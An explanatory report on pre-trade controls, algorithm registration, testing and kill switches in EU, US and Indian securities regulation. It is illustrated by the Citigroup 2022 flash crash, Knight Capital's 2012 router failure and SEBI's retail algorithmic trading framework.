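Four years later, the same London broker made a much larger mistake. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the most detailed public account. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, Citigroup was exposed to European share prices because of a client's trade in futures on a world share index. A trader set out to offset part of this exposure by selling a basket of European shares worth $58 million.

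The tool that could have calculated the basket was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the order management system. The screen had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. One unit was worth $7,684.40, so the system created a $444 billion basket of 349 orders in 13 countries.

The trader checked the total, but looked at a field that depended on an external price feed, which was also down. The system used minus one in place of the missing price, so the field displayed minus 58 million, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

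At 08:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 of them came from hard blocks and the rest from soft blocks. The hard blocks cancelled individual orders worth more than $2 billion or for more than 200 million shares. The soft blocks warned mainly of orders above $50 million or above 30% of a share's average daily volume. Another soft block covered baskets worth more than $100 million, but without the price feed it could report only that the value was unavailable. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without reading the whole list. A final window showed the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

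The orders then passed to Citigroup's execution system, which began selling the shares in small pieces over the day. Some of the system's controls worked. They refused a few orders because of missing data or closed markets, and suspended most of the others after trading began, largely because those orders were generating messages too quickly.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
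| Hard blocks cancelled | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system refused | 7 | $7 billion |
| Later controls suspended | 242 | $163 billion |
| Remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

One of these later controls suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised the percentage from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. On 2 May the control suspended only eight orders, fewer than it would have at 5%.

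The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave. The desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders because it was busy telephoning colleagues and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. A separate risk team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team did not send an email until 09:31, after the trader had found the mistake. At 09:07 the trader had opened a risk report, expecting to see that the firm was exposed to a fall in share prices, but it showed a large and growing bet that prices would fall. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the remaining orders at 09:10:30. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and the error cost it $48 million.

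An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes. The main Stockholm index fell by 7.9% and Belgium's by more than 5%, Fortune (2022) reported. European shares briefly lost about €300 billion in value, more than 200 times what Citigroup had sold. Prices recovered most of the loss that day. Bloomberg's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* quoted a market professional who blamed the other algorithms and stop orders (instructions to sell if a price falls to a certain level) that the first sales had set off. Citigroup's limits could not control those reactions, so the only reliable protection was to keep the basket from reaching the market. Nasdaq's Stockholm exchange found no reason to cancel the trades, according to investingLive's *Citi acknowledged that one of its trading desks was behind a flash* (2022).

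The FCA concluded that a hard block on the total value of the basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had had a $4 billion block since 2013, but the firm had never installed it in London. A hard block at 95% of a share's average daily volume would also have stopped all the orders. Citigroup had that block in London, but only for orders that took a different route to the market. Within two weeks, Citigroup had added both blocks, cut the limit on each order in a basket from $2 billion to $250 million, and returned the price control to 5%. The $4 billion limit is still almost 70 times what the trader meant to sell, so the other limits would have to catch errors below that amount.

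Citigroup also had reason to distrust its warnings before the trader's careless error in 2022, because it already knew that traders could dismiss them without anyone checking. An internal audit in August 2020 had found that nobody was monitoring how traders overrode soft blocks in the order management system. That November, another trader closed a warning window and later explained that such windows appeared often because of data problems.

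The FCA fined the London broker £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. Together, the fines exceeded the trading loss. The German regulator, BaFin, then fined Citigroup's German unit €12,975,000 (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). Markets Media (2024) reported that the unit had outsourced monitoring of its algorithmic trading to London but remained responsible for it. The crash also led ESMA and the national regulators to carry out the joint review of pre-trade controls that preceded the 2026 briefing.

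### Manipulation with valid orders

All these checks compare an order, or a running total of orders, with a size, price, rate or permission that the broker can specify beforehand. They work well against accidents, which tend to produce abnormal numbers, but they can miss deliberate market manipulation because a manipulator can keep every number within the normal range.

Suppose a trader wants to buy a company's shares cheaply. The trader places ten orders to sell 1,000 shares each, slightly above the market price, with no intention of selling. Other traders see what looks like heavy selling and lower their prices. The trader buys from them and cancels the ten orders. This is illegal and is called spoofing, or layering when the false orders are at several prices. Yet each order is of a reasonable size and price, and the trader has enough credit and is permitted to trade the shares. The orders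 are illegal because the trader plans to cancel them, and that plan does not appear in any of the orders.

A broker could limit how many orders a client cancels, but this would also catch honest market makers, who cancel most of their orders because prices keep moving. The SEC accepted that some active strategies predictably execute only a small percentage of their orders. To detect a wash trade, in which someone trades with themselves to create a false impression of activity, a broker has to connect a purchase with a sale and know that the same person is behind both. If the two accounts are at different brokers, neither broker can do this from its own records.

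Both regimes therefore leave manipulation mainly to surveillance after the trade. The SEC requires brokers to send reports of executed trades to their surveillance staff immediately, but it does not require immediate analysis. RTS 6 requires an automated system that can replay past orders and trades. The system must produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if the process is partly manual. The extra time lets staff compare many orders and look at what the client gained from them.

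Many firms are bad at detecting manipulation. FINRA found some whose systems could not detect spoofing, layering or wash trades, and others with poorly chosen alert thresholds, according to Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Even a good system usually identifies manipulation only after the client has made its profit. The broker can then report the client and refuse its next order, but cannot undo the effect on the people who traded at the false price.

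## Registering and tagging algorithms

Surveillance staff who find a suspicious pattern in yesterday's trading need to know which program produced it. An exchange that wants to stop a faulty program needs to identify that program's orders. People usually propose solving both problems by "registering" algorithms, but they use that word for four different measures.

| Measure | What it gives the regulator | EU | India, for retail clients |
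|---|---|---|---|
| The firm gives notice that it trades by algorithm | A list of firms | Yes | Brokers apply to the exchange |
| The firm or its staff need a licence | Someone it can punish | Usually the firm, not its programmers | Brokers do; software vendors need the exchange's acceptance |
| An authority registers or approves each algorithm | A chance to refuse it | No | Yes, except for slow programs that clients write themselves |
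| Each order carries a code for its program | A trail from order to program | Yes, and the firm picks the code | Yes, and the exchange issues the code |

Any of these can exist without the others. For example, FINRA's registration of algorithm developers lists people but does not record what their programs do. An investigator can use the code on an order to identify a program that no official has examined.

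### What EU law requires

Article 17(2) of MiFID II requires an investment firm that trades by algorithm to notify its home regulator, and the regulator of any venue where it trades as a member, that it does so. Contrary to a common claim, the firm does not have to register its algorithms, and it needs no regulator's approval for a new one. The home regulator may then ask for a description of the firm's strategies, the limits on its systems, its main controls and details of its testing. The draft that Dave Cliff criticised would have required firms to provide this description every year, but the final text requires it only when the regulator asks.

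Regulators now learn very little from being notified only that a firm uses algorithms. ESMA observes that professional trading without algorithms has become the exception, so a list of firms that use them would include nearly every professional trading firm. The power to demand details matters more, provided the regulator has some reason to question one firm rather than another.

The order codes come from a different part of the directive, Article 48(10), which requires exchanges to be able to identify orders generated by algorithms, and the different algorithms behind them, from flags that their members attach. Under the order-record rules that the European Commission adopted in 2016, the exchange's record of an order has one field for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and another for the person or algorithm responsible for executing it. If one program decides to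 buy a million shares and another chooses when to send each part of the order, the record can show both.

The firm makes up these codes itself. It has to give each algorithm its own code, use the code consistently and never reuse it for anything else. No central register lists what each code stands for, so an official has to ask the firm. This arrangement is often enough for investigations. If two unusual orders an hour apart carry the same code, the investigator knows they came from the same algorithm, provided the firm has been careful and honest.

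Orders from clients with direct electronic access are harder to trace. The field for the investment decision covers only people and programs inside the exchange's member firm, so the member leaves it blank if the decision was made elsewhere. In the earlier example, the Paris exchange's record would identify the Lisbon trading firm as the client but might not show which of its programs had gone wrong, so the broker in Frankfurt would have to find out.

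### How many algorithms does a firm have?

Identification codes for algorithms are useful only if firms agree on what counts as one algorithm. The EU's trade-reporting rules call for a separate identification code for each "set of code or trading strategy", but one strategy may use several pieces of software, and one piece of software may serve many strategies.

ESMA took up this problem in its 2026 briefing. MiFID II and RTS 6 refer to strategies in their rules on reporting, testing and surveillance, but don't define what counts as a single strategy. A firm can therefore treat its trading across many instruments and venues as one strategy or as thousands. For example, a market maker that runs the same code in 500 shares on six venues could report either one strategy or 3,000 without being clearly wrong.

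A supervisor's work is harder when a firm registers all its trading as one strategy, because nobody outside the firm can tell which part of it caused a disturbance. It is also harder when a firm registers 3,000 strategies, because somebody has to work out which of them are really the same. Firms must also test each strategy before using it, so lumping strategies together saves them money, and most firms would probably lean that way if left alone.

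ESMA's definition of an algorithm adds little to the legal definition of algorithmic trading. ESMA defines a strategy as decision logic, carried out by one or more algorithms, that pursues a defined trading objective. The market maker could still defend either number under this definition, because ESMA accepts that an objective can be specific to an instrument or a venue. More usefully, ESMA adds that a strategy must produce trading behaviour that an observer can see and distinguish from the rest. A supervisor can check that against the order records without reading any code. The briefing is not binding, though, so a regulator that wants comparable numbers will have to insist on them firm by firm.

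Some firms argue that they fall outside the definition of algorithmic trading because a person approves every order. ESMA rejects this, and counts the trading as algorithmic if software chose the price or the quantity, even if a person then approved the order. The definition does exclude programs that only alert a trader to an opportunity and leave the trader to decide on the order and enter it. The exemption for routing software doesn't cover "smart" routers that also set other parameters of an order. ESMA worries that firms will report too few algorithms, especially those in systems bought from someone else.

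### India's rules for retail investors

India offers the closest parallel to ordinary people using cheap automation. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's securities regulator, published guidelines on algorithmic trading in 2012, and institutions could run algorithms through direct market access. Demand for algorithmic trading then grew among retail investors, who could connect a program to their broker through an API, an interface that lets one program send instructions to another. Some wrote their own programs, and others subscribed to one from a software vendor.

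SEBI's circular *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (4 February 2025) brought retail algorithmic trading under a common set of rules. The broker is responsible for everything that comes through its API, and any algorithm vendor acts as the broker's agent. SEBI does not regulate the vendors, but stock exchanges must vet them and keep a list of those approved, and brokers may deal only with vendors on that list.

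Registration requirements depend on who wrote the program. Investors who write their own, whom the circular calls "tech-savvy", must register an algorithm only if it sends orders above a certain rate, which the brokers' standards forum later set at 10 orders a second. They may share a registered program only with a spouse, dependent children and dependent parents. Vendors and brokers must register every algorithm they offer, whatever its order rate, as the large broker Zerodha explained to its customers in *A comprehensive overview of NSE’s circular on the new retail algo trading* (2025).

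According to the National Stock Exchange of India's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025), a vendor's algorithm has to run on the broker's own servers, so that the broker keeps control of the risk. The broker is in an unusually strong position over these algorithms because it can switch them off as well as refuse their orders. Self-coders run their algorithms on their own machines.

### A fixed address and a code on every order

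Self-coders must connect from a static IP address, an internet address that stays the same, while most home connections get a new one from time to time. The broker keeps a list of permitted addresses, each tied to a client's access key. An order from any other address fails, even if the sender has stolen the key. According to Finsec Law's *NSE Releases Implementation Standards for Retail Participation in Algorithmic Trading*, clients can change their address at most once a calendar week and share it only with family, and the broker must log out every API session daily.

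This is a modest burden for most people. Another broker, Flattrade, puts the cost of a fixed IP address at ₹500 to ₹1,000 a month, roughly $5 to $11, in *Understanding NSE’s Guidelines for Client-Generated Algos*. But customers commenting on Zerodha's post complained that their internet providers wouldn't sell one to a household.

The broker can tell who is connecting from the address, but the exchange needs its own way to recognise the orders and uses two codes. One is a 15-digit number that shows how the order reached the market. NSE's *Corrigendum to “Safer participation of Retail investors in Algorithmic trading”* (2025) sets each of the first 12 digits to 4 for any order from a client's API. The thirteenth digit shows whether the order is algorithmic, and orders from these clients must always be marked as algorithmic. The other code identifies the algorithm. Each registered program has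 its own identifier, while all unregistered programs below the threshold use a generic one.

India's National Stock Exchange (NSE) rejects an order if the sender has marked it as non-algorithmic but it carries an algorithm's identifier. If an algorithmic order has a missing or invalid identifier, NSE fines the broker ₹10,000 a day for the first five instances and ₹50,000 a day after that.

India in effect defines an algorithmic order by the route it takes. This avoids ESMA's difficulties, since nobody has to decide what a client's software is doing. But an order counts as algorithmic even when an investor presses a button in home-made software to buy one share, while an order from software that fills in the form on the broker's ordinary website counts as manual unless the broker notices. SEBI partly addresses the second problem by telling brokers to detect all orders above the rate threshold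 and treat them as algorithmic, whatever their route.

The identifiers also let the exchange stop a single program. SEBI requires exchanges to be able to use a kill switch on all orders carrying a particular algorithm's identifier, so one command could halt a vendor's faulty program at every broker that offers it. This cannot work for a self-coder's unregistered program, which carries the generic identifier. Blocking that identifier would also cut off every other small trader who uses it, so someone has to block the client instead.

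### Registration or approval?

SEBI's circular requires brokers to get the exchange's permission for each algorithm and its approval for any change. But Tejas Khoday, of the broker FYERS, told customers that there is no "NSE approval queue" and that brokers simply register strategies with the proper documents. He compared the identifier to the tax number that every Indian taxpayer has. The two accounts may be compatible, because SEBI told exchanges to fast-track simple types of algorithm and to publish how long registration takes, and a fast enough approval would seem to brokers like simple registration.

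Scrutiny is meant to be greater when the customer can't see how an algorithm works. SEBI separates "white box" algorithms, whose logic is disclosed and which a user could replicate, from "black box" algorithms, whose logic the user does not know. A vendor of a black box must register as a research analyst, a regulated profession in India, and keep a detailed research report on each algorithm. If the logic changes, the vendor must register it as a new algorithm and write a new report.

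This treats selling a secret strategy much like selling investment advice, which is sensible because the customer is trusting someone else's judgement. It does little to show whether the program will malfunction, since a fully disclosed program can still have a bug and the exchange is told only that the research report exists. The rule on changes may also be hard to apply to systems that learn. A vendor that retrains a model every week has arguably changed its logic every week, and the circular does not specify how large a change has to be for the rule to apply.

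### Three postponements and the first results

The circular was supposed to take effect on 1 August 2025, but the timetable soon slipped. The brokers' forum had its deadline for writing the standards extended from 1 April to 1 May (RegAlert, *Extension of timeline for formulation of implementation standards pertaining to SEBI Circular*, 2025), and NSE released them on 5 May. The exchanges published their detailed instructions on 22 July, ten days before the circular was due to take effect. SEBI moved that date to 1 October after brokers and vendors asked for more time. The exchanges then issued clarifications and changes in the second half of September, and most brokers said they could not rebuild their systems in time.

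At that point SEBI (2025) let the brokers that were ready go ahead. The others had to apply to register at least one strategy by 31 October, finish registering their products and a few strategies by the end of November, and take part in a mock trading session by 3 January 2026. A broker that missed these dates could not take on new retail clients for API trading from 5 January. The full framework became binding on every broker on 1 April 2026.

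Most of the delay seems to have come from unfinished details, such as where programs should run, rather than from opposition to the principle. According to Zerodha's summary of the May standards, every program had to run on the broker's servers, even one that a client had written. Zerodha told a customer that this requirement would be dropped, but NSE eventually kept it for vendors' programs and had clients who wrote their own programs run them themselves. The staged deadlines were a good fix because they threatened a slow broker's new business without cutting off its existing customers.

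From 1 April, Angel One (2026), another large broker, accepted API orders only from registered addresses. NSE was still adding vendors on 31 July, when it provisionally accepted a white-box vendor in Bangalore (NSE, *Algo Provider*, 2026). Neither SEBI nor NSE seems to have published how many algorithms are registered, or whether faulty orders and customers' losses have fallen, so it is too early to say that the framework works.

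There is already evidence of one way to avoid the registration rule. On 20 November 2026 NSE warned brokers and vendors not to class ordinary investors as tech-savvy, according to Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026). The fixed-address route is only for people who write their own algorithms. If an investor uses a vendor's ready-made program through that route, both of them avoid the rule that the program must be registered and run on the broker's servers.

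NSE's remedy is a signed undertaking, which the broker must get from each tech-savvy client. In it, the client confirms that they are eligible and gives up the use of the exchange's complaints procedure for losses caused by the algorithm's logic. A broker that fails to get one pays ₹5,000 per client, up to ₹100,000. That ceiling applies to a first breach, according to Akila News' *શેરબજારમાં અલ્ગો ટ્રેડિંગના નિયમો બદલાયા* (2026), a report in Gujarati. A broker reaches the ceiling at 20 missing undertakings, and one with 2,000 missing would pay ₹50 (about 50 cents) for each, less than a month's fee for a fixed address. The undertaking may also harm the people it is supposed to protect, since a client whom a vendor talks into signing loses a means of complaint.

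### Regulation AT and the fight over source code

When the CFTC proposed Regulation AT in November 2015, many of the busiest algorithmic traders in US futures traded only their own money and were not registered with the agency. The proposal would have required those with direct electronic access to an exchange to register as "floor traders", a category Congress had created for people who stood in trading pits. The CFTC could then have directly set rules for their controls and testing.

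The CFTC's proposed Regulation AT would have required each firm to keep its source code, with a history of the changes, and make it available to the CFTC and the Department of Justice on the same terms as ordinary business records, so an official could have asked to see it without a subpoena. The CFTC would not have approved individual algorithms.

Trading firms regard their source code as the most valuable thing they own, and this clause overshadowed the rest of the proposal. They objected that code held by the government could leak or be stolen, and that a subpoena protected them by giving them a chance to contest the demand. In November 2016 the CFTC partly conceded, proposing that its staff would need either a subpoena or a "special call" authorised by the commissioners. The revised proposal also limited the rule to firms that traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day over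 six months. The agency estimated that this would cut the number of firms covered from about 420 to about 120.

J. Christopher Giancarlo, one of the commissioners, voted against the revision because the special call would still let the CFTC avoid the subpoena process. He became the agency's acting chairman two months later, after the change of president. The CFTC never adopted the rule and formally withdrew the proposal in 2020.

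The CFTC had provoked a dispute over access to source code, which it mostly didn't need. Source code can explain an accident afterwards, but the agency could already get it with a subpoena. It is much less useful for preventing accidents because, as Cliff argued, somebody has to read it and it keeps changing. The case for registration was stronger, because it would have given the CFTC direct authority over firms it could otherwise reach mainly through exchanges and brokers. Registration might have survived as a separate proposal, though many firms disliked it too.

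The principles that replaced Regulation AT in January 2021 put the duties on the futures exchanges. Besides running the pre-trade controls described earlier, exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, and must tell the CFTC promptly about significant ones. The principles don't create a register or give the CFTC access to code. They apply to all electronic orders, so the agency no longer has to define an algorithm, but it also has no list of the firms running algorithms.

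Indian traders have raised the same worry about secrecy, with less effect. A customer asked the broker Zerodha what justified making him disclose an algorithm to NSE. Zerodha answered that institutions already do this and that NSE has to keep the information confidential. SEBI also told the exchanges to work out protections such as non-disclosure agreements and encrypted submissions. India had required exchange approval for institutions' algorithms for years, which probably made it easier to ask the same of vendors. A retail trader who wants to keep a program private can stay below the threshold.

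### What a threshold of 10 orders a second catches

The threshold of 10 orders a second exempts nearly everyone who writes their own program. A program running constantly at that rate would send 225,000 orders in India's trading day of six and a quarter hours. Zerodha limits its API customers to 3,000 orders a day, which such a program would reach in five minutes, and says very few customers reach that limit. If every hobbyist had to register, the exchange would receive many filings about programs that place a dozen orders a day.

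The threshold also limits how fast unregistered traders can send orders. The broker must monitor the rate in real time and reject orders above the threshold unless they come from a registered algorithm. At 10 orders a second, the runaway program in the SEC's example would place $7.2 million of orders in two minutes instead of $720 million. That would still be a disaster for a household, though not for a market, and the broker's credit limit should stop the program well before it reaches that total.

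The limit applies separately to each exchange and each market segment, such as shares or derivatives. A client who trades shares and derivatives on both of India's main exchanges could therefore send 40 orders a second. Opening more connections at the same broker doesn't raise the limit, because each user may run an unregistered algorithm on only one access key. A user discussing *A Comprehensive Overview of NSE’s New Retail Algo Trading Framework* in an online forum suggested using several accounts or brokers, or adding a one-second delay. Adding a delay does what the rule intends, which is to slow the program down, but using several brokers is a loophole because each broker sees only its own share of the orders.

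Regulators have also drawn such lines by average speed and by volume. Under MiFID II, a firm that trades its own money can count as a high-frequency trader, and so need a licence, if it averages two messages a second in a single instrument or four across a venue. (Other conditions also apply, such as having equipment built for speed.) The CFTC's revised proposal used the number of contracts traded. Three imaginary programs, each the only one its owner runs, show how much the choice matters:

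| Program | India: more than 10 orders in a second | EU: average of 4 messages a second | CFTC, 2016: 20,000 contracts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends 15 one-contract orders in one second, once a day | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Sends 5 one-contract orders a second all day and cancels nearly all of them | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Trades 30,000 contracts a day in 300 large orders | Missed | Missed | Caught |

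India's rate threshold is a reasonable way to decide who must register, but a poor measure of how much harm a program could do. The program in the last row could do the most damage with a single mistake, yet it falls below the threshold. Mizuho's error in 2005 took just one order. The threshold doesn't catch spoofing either, since the ten false sell orders in the earlier example fit within a single second without crossing it. NSE does forbid algorithms to use market orders, which accept any available price, and this removes one way a slow program can do harm. Otherwise, these cases depend on the price and size checks, which apply to every order whether or not the program is registered.

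The registration scheme is weakest when many people run the same program. The rule for vendors covers programs that are sold, but people can trade with a free script as if each had written it. If 10,000 people run it at one order a second, each stays far below the registration threshold while together they send 10,000 orders a second. Every order carries the generic identifier, so the exchange cannot tell that they have a common source. People who copied the script did not develop it and so don't qualify as tech-savvy, but the broker has little more than their signed undertaking as evidence. A language model can also write a different version for each user, which makes it hard to determine who developed each one.

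## Testing programs before use and stopping them when they fail

The code on an order helps an exchange find a faulty program only after the program has started trading. Firms can catch many faults earlier by testing, and they need a way to shut a program down when testing has missed one. RTS 6 regulates both testing and shutdown in detail. US securities rules leave more to the broker, and the SEC's case against the broker Knight Capital shows how both can fail at the same firm.

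### Tests before a program trades

RTS 6 requires a firm to have a clear method for testing a program before first using it or substantially updating it, and someone chosen by senior management must authorise the launch. The method must ensure that the program does nothing unintended, keeps working when markets are under stress, and can be switched off. The European Commission exempted only programs that choose investments and leave people to place the orders by hand.

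Firms must run these tests in an environment separate from their live systems. RTS 6 counts market data, databases and risk controls as part of the live environment, so separating the trading software alone is not enough. In October 2011, Knight Capital lost nearly $7.5 million by using test data in live trading, according to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). After a weekend disaster-recovery exercise, one of its desks mistakenly kept using the test data on Monday morning to generate automatic quotes.

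A program must also pass a conformance test, which checks that it exchanges messages correctly with the trading venue or the broker providing access. The matching duties for venues are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), known as RTS 7. Venues must provide a facility for conformance tests, and members must use it. The tests cover placing, changing and cancelling orders, and what happens when the connection drops or the price feed fails. (A failed price feed helped to hide Citigroup's mistake in 2022.)

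A program can pass a conformance test and still send a correctly formatted order to buy at ten times the market price. Venues must therefore also make members certify that they have tested each algorithm against disorderly markets, and explain how. The venue must offer a simulator or dummy securities for this purpose, but members may test elsewhere. The venue need not check the quality of the tests, so it may receive little more than a signed declaration. Even a good simulator cannot fully reproduce how other firms' programs will react to a new one.

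For that reason, RTS 6 also requires a cautious launch. The firm must first limit the number of securities the program trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it can build up, and the number of venues it uses. It should also watch the program more closely, even if the program has worked well in another market. RTS 6 gives no figures for these limits and sets no minimum period. A firm might start a program designed to trade 500 stocks on six venues with five stocks on one venue and a position limit of $100,000, then raise the limits as results come in.

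FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09*, US guidance from 2015, suggests a similar pilot phase and recommends that someone other than the developers do the testing. FINRA says firms must have suitable procedures for testing algorithms, but it presents these two practices as suggestions.

Once a year, EU firms must also test their systems at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. ESMA accepts that the volume test is harder to run, because it covers everything from generating an order to settling the records afterwards, so ESMA asks only for reasonable assurance. Because the tests look back only six months, they become easier after a quiet half-year, although the next shock may be just as large. Trading venues need capacity for twice the highest message rate of the previous five years, which would be a better standard for firms too.

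### When a retrained model becomes a new program

RTS 6 requires someone designated by senior management to review any material change to the live trading environment. For changes to the software, the firm must record what changed and when, who made the change and who approved it. The regulation does not define "material", but ESMA's 2026 briefing defines a material change as any modification that may alter a program's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. It lists changes after which firms should consider retesting, including new pricing rules, a different data supplier, changes to the kill switch, and the retraining of a machine-learning component.

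The rules work best for software that people edit by hand, because an engineer can compare the old code with the new. Retraining a model changes large sets of numbers inside it, and an engineer can learn little from reading them about how the model will behave. The firm's records may therefore show when someone retrained the model but not how its behavior will change.

Almost any retraining "may alter" behaviour, so on a strict reading a firm that retrains a model every night would have to test and approve about 250 versions a year. It would probably automate the approval, so no person would really decide whether to approve each version. A looser reading would let the firm replace most of the model's behaviour without a new test. Models that adjust themselves while trading are even harder to test and approve, because they don't pause between versions and no particular person makes the change.

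ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a model initially builds positions of up to $1 million, and each weekly recalibration raises that limit by 2%. After a year, the model builds positions of up to $2.8 million. The firm can catch this by comparing each version with the last one it tested, rather than with the previous week's version. If it retested whenever the difference passed 10%, it would retest this model after five weeks.

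A firm could test a self-adjusting model across the whole range of settings it can reach and block it from going outside that range. This is practical for a program that tunes three settings but much less so for a neural network with millions. For a neural network, the firm has to rely more on pre-trade limits that the model cannot change and on rerunning a fixed set of test scenarios at regular intervals. Those scenarios will catch only the kinds of failure someone thought to include.

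### Who can stop a program in the EU

Article 12 of RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, including its clients' orders, on every venue it is connected to. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Without that information, it would have to cancel every order to stop one faulty program.

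ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows a firm to combine switches and procedures across several systems instead of using a single switch, provided that it can immediately withdraw all orders, or any subset of them, with one decision.

A useful kill switch has to cancel the orders a firm has already sent and shut down the program, which could otherwise send more a moment later. Article 12 covers only the orders already sent. The European Commission dealt with the program in Article 14, which requires arrangements for shutting it down.

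Other parties can act if the firm does not:

| Party | Suspending the firm's access | Cancelling its open orders |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | Can ask the venue | Can cancel on every venue, or ask a venue to do it if its own systems fail |
| The trading venue | Can suspend on its own initiative | Can cancel after it or the regulator has started a suspension, or if there are erroneous duplicates |
| The clearing member, which stands behind the firm's trades | Can ask the venue | No separate power in RTS 7 |
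| The clearing house | Can ask the venue, if its own rules allow | No separate power in RTS 7 |
| The regulator | Can ask the venue | Can have the venue cancel, by starting a suspension |

A venue's kill switch works only on that venue. If a faulty program trades on five venues, the firm, or the broker that gives it access to all five, can stop it much faster than the five venues can by acting separately.

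RTS 6 requires firms to be able to cancel orders "immediately" but sets no time limit in seconds. After the five seconds allowed for an alert, the speed depends mostly on how quickly staff notice it, decide that it is serious, and find someone with the authority to act. To shorten this process, RTS 6 requires firms to have a policy on using the switch. Compliance staff must either have direct access to it or be able at all times to contact someone who does. Exchanges and regulators must always be able to reach the staff who monitor trading, and the firm must test these contact arrangements periodically.

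### Whether US rules require a kill switch

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release adopting Rule 15c3-5, calls for controls that "systematically limit" a broker's financial exposure. The rule does not mention a kill switch, but a control that rejects every order that would exceed a credit limit will stop a runaway program automatically, although orders it has already sent stay open.

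The rule's general requirement that controls be "reasonably designed" addresses some of what its specific requirements leave out. In the Knight case, the SEC found a violation partly because the firm's staff had no adequate guidance on responding to serious incidents, including when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A broker that could not disconnect such a system would therefore struggle to argue that its controls met the standard. FINRA's 2015 guidance goes further and suggests that firms be able to disable an algorithm quickly, in as few steps as possible.

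Exchanges also offer their own kill switches. NYSE has one that cancels a firm's orders and blocks new ones until someone lifts the block, but the exchange tells firms not to rely on its tools as their only protection.

In futures markets, the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2020), the notice withdrawing its earlier proposal, rejected detailed requirements for particular risk controls. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, when the agency proposed principles to replace them, it cited the kill switch at CME, the Chicago futures exchange group, as an existing practice consistent with those principles.

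A US broker may well have as good a kill switch as a European one. The EU approach has the advantage that an examiner can ask to see the switch work without first arguing that a reasonable firm would have one.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was one of the largest brokers in US shares. Its trading for itself and its customers made up about 10% of the national total. A Knight router called SMARS split customers' parent orders into child orders and sent these to exchanges and other venues. SMARS alone usually accounted for at least 1% of US share trading.

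The fault dated to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function in the router called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it from sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software. This meant that Power Peg would keep sending orders if it ran again, but Knight did not retest it. The SEC concluded that a retest could have revealed the problem. Deleting the unused code would have removed the problem.

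In July 2012 Knight was preparing the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. From 27 July, Knight installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one.

Knight needed to check that all eight servers were running the new code. More testing of that code would not have caught the problem, because the code worked. The SEC found that a written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation could have prevented the incident. Installing the code in stages did not reveal the problem either, presumably because no orders for the new programme would arrive until 1 August.

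The first warning came at 8:01 that morning, when an internal system responded to some customers' orders for early trading by e-mailing a group of staff. The e-mails named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The system had sent 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. If the firm had connected them to its monitoring, it might have found the fault before the server sent any bad orders.

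Once the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg and kept sending child orders for each of the 212 parent orders it received, no matter how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this to the router. Comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have exposed the loop. The running total that ESMA now expects, or the repeated-execution throttle in RTS 6, could have stopped it automatically.

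Knight had a price check, but it did not apply to these 212 orders, which had arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but had not linked it to any control that could block orders. If the positions grew at an even rate, they increased by about $2.5 million a second, so a hard block at $2 million would have stopped the router within the first second.

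Senior staff could see positions building up in the account, but their monitoring tool did not show the limit, raised no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

Knight's technology team then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This made the problem worse, because new orders then activated the old Power Peg code on those servers too. The only control left was to disconnect the router, which they could do without understanding the fault. Cancelling open orders would not have been enough, because the router kept sending new ones.

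Over about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks and was short about $3.15 billion in the other 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20% of the trading and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, it accounted for more than half the trading and prices moved by more than 10%.

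Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute the router ran. If the loss had built up evenly, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million.

In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. It had already merged with another trading firm, GETCO. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the risk of such a loss should already have given Knight a much stronger reason to be careful than the risk of a penalty did.

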